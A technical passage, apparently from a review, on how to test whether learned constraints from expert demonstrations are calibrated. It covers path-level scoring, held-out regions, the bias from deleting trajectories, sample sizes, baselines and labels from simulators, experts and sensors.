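*From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) illustrates the difference between single and joint predictions with a coin. One forecaster thinks each toss independently has a 1/3 chance of tails. Another thinks the coin has a 1/3 chance of always landing tails and a 2/3 chance of always landing heads. Both give a 1/3 chance of tails on any single toss, but the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of about 0.00002, while the second gives it 1/3. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) also found that neural network methods that looked alike on single predictions differed clearly when the test scored ten predictions together.

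To test path risks directly, the tester can choose paths through undemonstrated states before looking at the ground truth. The learner draws many constraints from its posterior, and the share that forbid any state on a path is that path's predicted risk. The tester then labels each path by whether the true constraint forbids any state on it, and draws a reliability diagram for paths. Of the paths rated 0.1, one in ten should contain a forbidden state. The earlier proof for single states also applies to paths, so an exact learner passes when the constraints come from its own prior. As with single states, adding environments improves the test more than adding paths.

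The tester can also score the whole pattern of labels. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the pattern that occurred, so lower is better. Suppose ten cells are all forbidden 10 per cent of the time and all allowed otherwise. A learner that gives these two patterns their correct probabilities has an average score of 0.33. A learner that gives each cell an independent 10 per cent chance of being forbidden averages 3.25. Both learners average 0.33 per cell if each cell is scored separately.

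In a large building, ten random cells will rarely be in the same room, so a joint test on them may reveal little about the links between cells. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) found a similar problem for inputs with many dimensions and recommends testing random pairs instead. For constraints, a tester could choose pairs of neighbouring cells. If each cell is forbidden 10 per cent of the time, both should be forbidden in 100 of 1,000 environments when they are always forbidden together, but in 10 when they are independent. This test needs two labels per environment, but it can't replace the test on paths. Three states can each be forbidden half the time and be independent in every pair, yet a path through all three could have a risk of 0.75 or 1.

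The same problem arises when people judge the safety of a trajectory. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* suggests, as one option, multiplying the shares of people who approve of each step. If the same 70 per cent of people approve of all ten steps, 70 per cent approve of the trajectory, but the product is 0.03.

Scoring whole paths also removes the disagreement about the car 20 m from the wall. Every path that continues from there until the car stops includes the crash, so the path is forbidden whether the tester uses the failure set or the tube. The two labels can differ only if the tester ends the path while the car is still moving.

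## How to withhold a region and score predictions there

To test states like b, the tester needs places that the expert never visited for reasons unrelated to the constraint. None of the studies described so far keeps its demonstrations out of a chosen region and then reports the calibration error there. The protocol below is a synthesis of ideas from several of them, not an established standard:

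1. Draw a ground-truth constraint, first from the learner's own prior and later from the altered populations described above.
2. Choose a region at random, without looking at the constraint.
3. Give the expert tasks that offer no good reason to enter the region, and use the same tasks whatever the constraint is.
4. Record the demonstrations, run the learner on all of them and save its posterior. From then on, nobody may adjust the learner.
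5. Choose test states in the region by a rule fixed in advance, without regard to where the learner's policy goes, and score the saved q(s) against the constraint.
6. Repeat with a new constraint, several hundred times.

The withheld region has to be random because a region chosen for looking interesting probably contains an obstacle, so more of it would be forbidden than the prior implies. The posterior has to be frozen before scoring because most learners have settings that someone could adjust after seeing the results. For example, someone who sees false alarms in the region and then raises the stopping threshold has used the region as training data.

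Uniform sampling is the simplest rule for choosing test states. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) measures the overlap between the learned and true constraints on points drawn uniformly from the state space, visited or not. Qiu and colleagues also sampled at random, but gave no accuracy for a seven-joint robot arm because of the difficulty of sampling a seven-dimensional space. However, 10,000 random configurations are enough to estimate the forbidden share of any one map to within about one percentage point, whatever the number of dimensions. Deciding which configurations matter is harder, since planners would never consider many of them. The tester could draw many random starts and goals, compute the best route for each while ignoring the constraint, and sample states from those routes.

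### Deleted trajectories look like avoidance

Withholding a region by deleting every recorded demonstration that enters it ruins the test, because the learner infers from the missing trajectories that the demonstrators avoided the region.

In the route example, let h be a state on the short route, forbidden as before in 200 of 1,000 environments. The tester wants one demonstration per environment that avoids h:

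| What the tester does about trajectories through h | Environments scored | Share with h forbidden | Learner's q(h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them, and scores h only where the expert avoided it | 295 | 68% | 0.68 |
| Deletes them and records again until the expert takes the detour | 1,000 | 20% | 0.68 |
| Deletes them, but corrects the learner's model for the deletion | 1,000 | 20% | 0.20 |
| Sets a task in which the route through h is worth 10 less | about 1,000 | 20% | 0.20 |

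The learner in the second row uses exact inference and the right prior, yet it appears to be wrong by 0.48. With three demonstrations per environment, its rating rises to 0.993 while the real share stays at 20 per cent. Where h is allowed, the tester must record about 25 trajectories to obtain three detours, and the learner has no information about the other 22.

Deleting trajectories without recording replacements is no better. If the tester records three trajectories and deletes the two that pass through h, the learner sees only a detour and gives h a 0.68 probability of being forbidden. But h is certainly allowed, because the expert went through it in both deleted trajectories.

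The first row is safe because the learner sees everything the expert did. The tester may also discard an entire environment in which the expert entered the region, since that decision depends only on the demonstrations. An exact learner remains calibrated under any such selection, as proved earlier. Editing what the learner sees within an environment breaks this guarantee.

### Changing the tasks or modelling the deletion

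The correction in the third row changes the demonstrator model. Let H be the withheld region. If the tester keeps only trajectories that avoid H, the probability of a kept trajectory ξ is

P(ξ | C, ξ avoids H) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z_H(C) if C allows ξ, and 0 if it does not,

where Z_H(C) is the sum of exp(βR) over the trajectories that C allows and that stay out of H. Neither part of the fraction depends on which states in H are forbidden. The demonstrations therefore provide no direct evidence about them, and q(h) stays at 0.2 when the prior treats the states as independent.

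This method works on existing recordings, but the tester has to know exactly which trajectories are missing and why. The tester must also keep the number of deletions from the learner, because even one deletion proves that some route through H is open. The corrected program isn't the one users will run, so a good result for it may not hold for theirs.

Changing the tasks doesn't alter the learner, so it seems the better choice whenever the tester controls the expert. The expert may still enter H, because a maximum-entropy expert has some chance of entering any state it can reach. The constraint can also push the expert into H by blocking the usual route. When that happens, the tester can keep the demonstration and score only the states in H that remain unvisited.

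The choice of tasks can also reveal the constraint. Suppose a robot can start at u or v, each forbidden with probability 0.2, and the tester picks at random among the allowed starts. If three demonstrations in a row begin at u, the probability that v is forbidden rises to 0.667, because the tester would probably have picked v by then if it were allowed. A learner that assumes the tester chose starts without knowing the constraint keeps this probability at 0.2, and appears miscalibrated because of how the tester chose the tasks.

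Many simulations choose starts this way, since an expert can't begin in a forbidden state. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, drew 100 random start-goal pairs for a simulated pendulum, all from states where it could still avoid the forbidden region, and kept the 65 that it could connect within five seconds. That is reasonable for ranking possible constraints, which was their aim, but it could distort a calibration test. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, avoided the problem by fixing the demonstration tasks in advance and using the same ones for every constraint. To ensure such tasks are always possible, a tester can reserve some starts and goals that the constraint generator never forbids, and build this into the learner's prior.

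Some learners get an unvisited region wrong even when the tester has removed no data. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), the expert's trajectories stayed close to an obstacle, and the learned constraint also marked the space further away as a violation. The paper describes this result as "expected". This is the kind of learner error that a held-out region is meant to expose.

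The tester should also keep track of any other data the learner uses. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) use a neural network to infer a distribution over rewards instead of constraints. They note that training shapes this distribution only where there are data, and recommend adding states from beyond the demonstrations, such as those in the current policy's trajectories. A constraint learner that does the same may have trained on the withheld region even without demonstrations there. Its ratings in that region would then be a different kind of prediction from ratings in places where it had no data.

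### What counts as outside the demonstrations

The simplest definition of an undemonstrated state is one with zero visits, but in a continuous space the number of such states depends on the size of the grid cells. Stocking and colleagues divided their pendulum's angles and speeds into 100 cells in one version and 1,600 in another. A trajectory that crosses 20 cells of the coarse grid leaves 80 per cent of them unvisited. The same trajectory crosses about 80 cells of the fine grid and leaves 95 per cent unvisited.

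Distance from the nearest demonstrated state doesn't have this problem, but it depends on units. For the pendulum, someone has to decide how many radians count as much as one radian per second. Distance can also be misleading near obstacles, since a state half a metre from the expert's path may be on the other side of a wall. In the route example, a and b could both be one cell away from the detour, even though the demonstrations provide information only about a.

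A third definition measures that difference directly, by how much the probability of the demonstrations depends on the state's status:

L(s) = P(D | s is forbidden) / P(D | s is allowed).

For state a, L is 8.4 after one detour and about 590 after three. For b it is 1 in both cases. Stocking and colleagues compute the main ingredient, Φ, which is the probability that an expert who isn't subject to a constraint would break it by chance. If N demonstrations all avoid the forbidden cell, L is 1/(1 − Φ)^N. When there is at most one possible constraint, with prior probability P(C), its posterior probability is

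P(C | N demonstrations avoid it) = P(C) / [P(C) + (1 − Φ)^N (1 − P(C))].

The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator where Bayes' rule requires a plus. With the minus sign, state a would have a probability of 1.9 after one detour.

Even a poor route becomes informative after enough demonstrations, so Φ also limits how many the tester can record. Doubling the odds that a state is forbidden takes six demonstrations if the route through it is worth 2 less than the detour, and about 15,000 if it is worth 10 less. The tester could call a state uninformed when L is below 1.25, since an L that low would raise a prior of 0.2 to no more than 0.24.

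L has two drawbacks. It depends on a model of the expert, so in a simulation the tester should compute it with the simulated expert's real β, not the learner's assumed one. It also mixes direct evidence with evidence that comes through other states. Under the linked prior described earlier, L for b is about 15 after three detours, although the expert had no reason to go near b. If the tester holds the rest of the constraint fixed, L for b goes back to 1. Computing it both ways separates the states into groups that fail for different reasons:

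| Group | Example | What an error would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Visited | Any state on the detour | A mistake in the program, since q(s) should be 0 |
| Unvisited, with direct evidence | a | A wrong model of the expert, or a poor approximation |
| Unvisited, with evidence only through other states | b under the linked prior | A link that real sites don't have |
| Unvisited, with no evidence | b under the independent prior | A wrong base rate, or a network that extrapolates badly |

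The tester should report every score separately for each group. Zero visits is enough to define the first group, but distance is still worth reporting because anyone can compute it without a model of the expert.

### Blocks from ecology

Ecologists have a similar problem when they predict where a species lives from surveys of scattered sites. Neighbouring sites resemble each other, and if the test sites are chosen at random, most of them lie close to a training site, so the model seems more accurate than it would be in an unsurveyed area. In spatial block cross-validation, ecologists divide the map into large blocks, fit the model to all but one, test it on that one and repeat this for every block. David Roberts and colleagues recommended blocking for such data in a 2017 review, but warned that removing a block can also remove a whole type of habitat, which forces the model to extrapolate.

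Alexandre Wadoux and colleagues objected in 2021 that blocking is the wrong way to measure the accuracy of a whole map. In their simulations, it made maps look much less accurate than they were, whereas a random sample of the mapped area gave an unbiased estimate. Both positions seem right for their own purposes, since blocking estimates how well a model does far from its data, and random sampling estimates how well it does on average over an area.

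For constraints, the size of the block should therefore depend on how far the planner will go beyond the demonstrations. In a square block 20 m wide, the average point is 3.3 m from the edge. If the planner usually stays within about a metre of where some expert has been, a block 6 m wide is a fairer test.

Ecologists can drop the surveys inside a block because a survey at one site isn't a choice to avoid another. Demonstrations are choices, so dropping the ones that enter a block creates the deletion problem. The tester can still use ecology's blocks, but has to keep demonstrations out of them by changing the tasks. Surveys can also record that a species is absent, whereas demonstrations only label states as allowed.

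### Scores and baselines

The signed error is the average of q(s) minus the observed frequency. A positive value means that the learner is too cautious. It is easy to interpret, but errors in opposite directions cancel, so the tester also needs a Brier or log score. The third number, which matters most to a planner, is how many of the states that the learner rates below the planning threshold are forbidden.

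Two simple predictors help to put these scores in context. One gives every unvisited state its prior probability, and the other forbids everything that no demonstration visited. Suppose 20 per cent of the states in the group without evidence are forbidden, and a faulty network rates half of them at 0.02 and the other half at 0.38, at random:

| Predictor | Signed error | Brier score | Log score | Share rated below 0.05 | Forbidden among those |
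|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone (0.2) | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 | 0% | – |
| Forbid everything unseen (1.0) | +0.80 | 0.800 | infinite | 0% | – |
| Faulty network | 0 | 0.192 | 0.69 | 50% | 20% |

The network's signed error is zero, and its Brier score is only slightly worse than the prior's. Yet a planner with a threshold of 0.05 would enter half of these states, and a fifth of those are forbidden. If the prior is right, no learner can beat it on average in this group, so the test is whether the learner does worse.

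For states like a, the ranking of the baselines reverses. After one detour, the expected Brier score is 0.22 for an exact learner, 0.32 for a rule that forbids everything unseen, and 0.45 for the prior alone. After three detours, the exact learner and the rule that forbids everything unseen both score 0.007. If every unvisited state in a benchmark is like a, then with enough demonstrations, no learner can do noticeably better than that rule, which learns nothing about constraints.

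The rule that forbids everything unseen resembles some methods in use, including the one Papadopoulos and Vouros propose. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, two simple methods learned constraints from one robot, and those constraints kept two new robots from committing any violations. But the new robots earned less reward than an agent that ignored constraints, probably because the methods had forbidden too much.

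### How many maps

Suppose the tester wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1 per cent of the states the planner would enter are forbidden. If the real rate were 1 per cent, n independent states would all be allowed with probability 0.99^n. This falls below 0.05 at n = 299, so the tester needs 299 independent states, all of them allowed. If one is forbidden, the tester needs 473.

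A good learner can easily fail this test. If the real rate of forbidden states is 0.5 per cent, half the limit, the chance that all 299 states are allowed is only 22 per cent. If the rate is 0.1 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent. A test with a larger sample that permits a few forbidden states makes such failures less likely.

Like the cells of the storage room described earlier, cells on the same map are not independent. If each of M maps contributes m cells, and ρ is the correlation between the labels of two cells on the same map, the sample is about as informative as

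M m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cells. With 100 maps, 400 cells per map and a correlation of 0.25, that is 40,000/100.75, or about 397. At a true frequency of 0.2, the standard error is 0.02, ten times what 40,000 independent cells would give. More cells per map would hardly help, since the figure can never exceed 100/0.25 = 400. With only ten cells per map, the tester would still have the equivalent of 308 while labelling a fortieth as many.

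These 397 cells would satisfy the requirement of 299 if the tester knew the correlation, but a sample with no forbidden cells provides no estimate of it. If each region were either wholly allowed or wholly forbidden, the 100 maps would count as only 100 cases, and the real rate could be as high as 3 per cent. It is safer to draw 299 maps and score one cell on each, chosen at random from those the planner would enter.

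For the other scores, the tester can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole maps. This means drawing 100 maps at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, keeping all the cells of each one and recomputing the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results give an approximate interval. Resampling individual cells would make the interval about ten times too narrow in this example. To compare two learners, the tester should run both on the same maps and resample the difference between their scores. If no cell in the sample is forbidden, every resample will give a frequency of zero, so the interval is useless and the 299-map rule works better.

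### Studies that test beyond the demonstrated tasks

Several recent studies withhold tasks or layouts, which is close to withholding a region. Ye and colleagues go furthest. In their benchmark, a robot with a hidden fault, such as a joint that can't turn past some angle, carries an object with a healthy robot. A third robot watches, infers the fault and then replaces the healthy robot on a new task, where obstacles force movements that the demonstrations may not have included.

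The observer computes a probability for each candidate fault. There are 475 candidates in the hardest setting, where both arms stand on moving bases. The observer uses both robots' actions, because when a healthy partner compensates for a movement, that is evidence the other robot can't make it. With fixed bases, ignoring the partner's actions roughly doubled the error in the inferred limits.

With moving bases, the share of the constraint description that was wrong fell from 0.190 after one demonstration to 0.009 after eight. On the new tasks, the team succeeded 63.0 per cent of the time, compared with 70.4 per cent for an observer that knew the true limits. Directly imitating the demonstrations never succeeded on them in any setting.

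Ye and colleagues did not test whether the probabilities were calibrated, although their method produces everything needed to do so. They evaluated only three fixed faults per setting, which gives too few constraints for such a test. Even with no errors in three cases, the error rate could still be 63 per cent. Drawing several hundred faults from the list of candidates seems feasible, since trained networks already do most of the scoring in the harder settings.

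Zhang and colleagues tested their learned maze constraints by planning from 20 different starts. In the zigzag maze, the robot spent 9.3 per cent of its time steps in forbidden positions with the constraint learned by CF-KKT, and 20.9 per cent with the one learned by an earlier method. With the true constraint it still spent 6.0 per cent there, because its controller cut corners. About two thirds of the violations under CF-KKT may therefore come from the controller. Scoring q(s) directly would keep the controller's errors out of the result.

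*ILCL* (2025) learns rules about the order and timing of events, and tests them in new environments. In one task, a robot inserts a peg into a shallow hole tilted up to 90 degrees either way. The test measures how well policies trained with the learned rules reproduce the constrained behaviour. Stocking and colleagues used random starts and goals, and found that after nine demonstrations the true constraint usually ranked among the five most likely of 100 candidates. Neither result shows how often constraints given a probability of 0.2 are real.

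Calibration tests are more advanced in research on rewards than in research on constraints. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues test whether their reward distributions are calibrated in randomly generated grids, where a slower method can sample from the exact posterior for comparison. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports the ECE, Brier scores and reliability diagrams for predictions of which of two options a person prefers. Its test data always list the preferred option second, so its diagrams cover only half of the probability scale. This loses little information for preferences, because a 0.3 chance of preferring one option is a 0.7 chance of preferring the other. But tests of constraint learners need to cover the whole scale, because planners use the low end and a learner can be accurate at one end and wrong at the other.

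### Recordings of real drivers

With recordings of highway traffic, the tester can't draw the constraint or choose the tasks. Nobody can label the states that drivers never enter, because the recordings don't show whether the drivers were avoiding danger, obeying a rule or had no reason to go there. The recordings may also already have the deletion problem. If someone removed collisions and near misses before publishing the data, or kept only complete journeys, some of the apparent avoidance comes from that editing.

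Part of the model can still be tested without labels. Stocking and colleagues compared the predicted chance that a demonstration enters each cell with the share of demonstrations that did. A tester could do this with drivers whose recordings weren't used in training. A large gap would show that the model of the expert is wrong, which is one source of error at states like a. The comparison can't show whether states like b are forbidden, because the predicted and observed shares there are close to zero either way.

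A simulator can supply labels for physical constraints. The tester can rebuild a stretch of road in simulation, send a car into the states that drivers avoided and see whether it crashes. The accuracy of these labels depends on how well the simulator models tyres and weather. A simulator also can't reveal legal or social rules that its designers didn't already know.

Experts can fill some of these gaps. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point out that risky situations may be rare in natural recordings, so they choose the starting point from which one more demonstration should be most informative and ask the expert to continue from there. Qiu and colleagues choose both the start and the goal. For constraints, if the best route for the new task passes through a state like b, such a request can turn it into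 one like a, because one visit is enough to show that b is allowed.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues show that an earlier rule for choosing questions can pick the same useless state forever. The rule picks states where the expert's next action is hard to predict. In their example, the state is a jail that the agent can't leave. All actions there are equally good, so the expert's choice remains unpredictable however much the learner knows.

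A person can also judge behaviour without demonstrating it. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) had a robot find the state where its policy might lose the most, show what it would do from there, and ask someone to mark the good and bad parts. They also tested their approach on a simulated three-lane highway, giving demonstrations by keyboard. That task had no true reward to compare the learned reward with.

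To use such answers as a test, the tester has to save q(s) before asking. The best questions for learning concentrate on uncertain states, so they would leave states rated 0.01 almost unchecked. The tester should therefore draw a random sample from each range of ratings, including the low ones. Mistakes in the answers limit what the test can show. If 1 per cent of the states are forbidden and the expert misjudges 5 per cent of both forbidden and permitted states, the expert will call 5.9 per cent of all states forbidden. Even a perfect learner would then appear to underestimate the danger by a factor of about six.

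Sensors can provide labels while the robot works, as they did for the quadrotor. The program would record q(s) for every state within range before the sensor reads it, then compare q(s) with the reading. This checks some states that counting violations would miss, because a robot can see into places that it refuses to enter. But the robot sees only what lies near its routes, and those routes depend on the ratings being tested, which biases the sample of states checked. A robot could reduce this bias by occasionally going to look at a randomly chosen state that it had ruled out, from a position that it knows to be safe. For rules that leave no visible trace, people who know the rules would still have to provide the labels.
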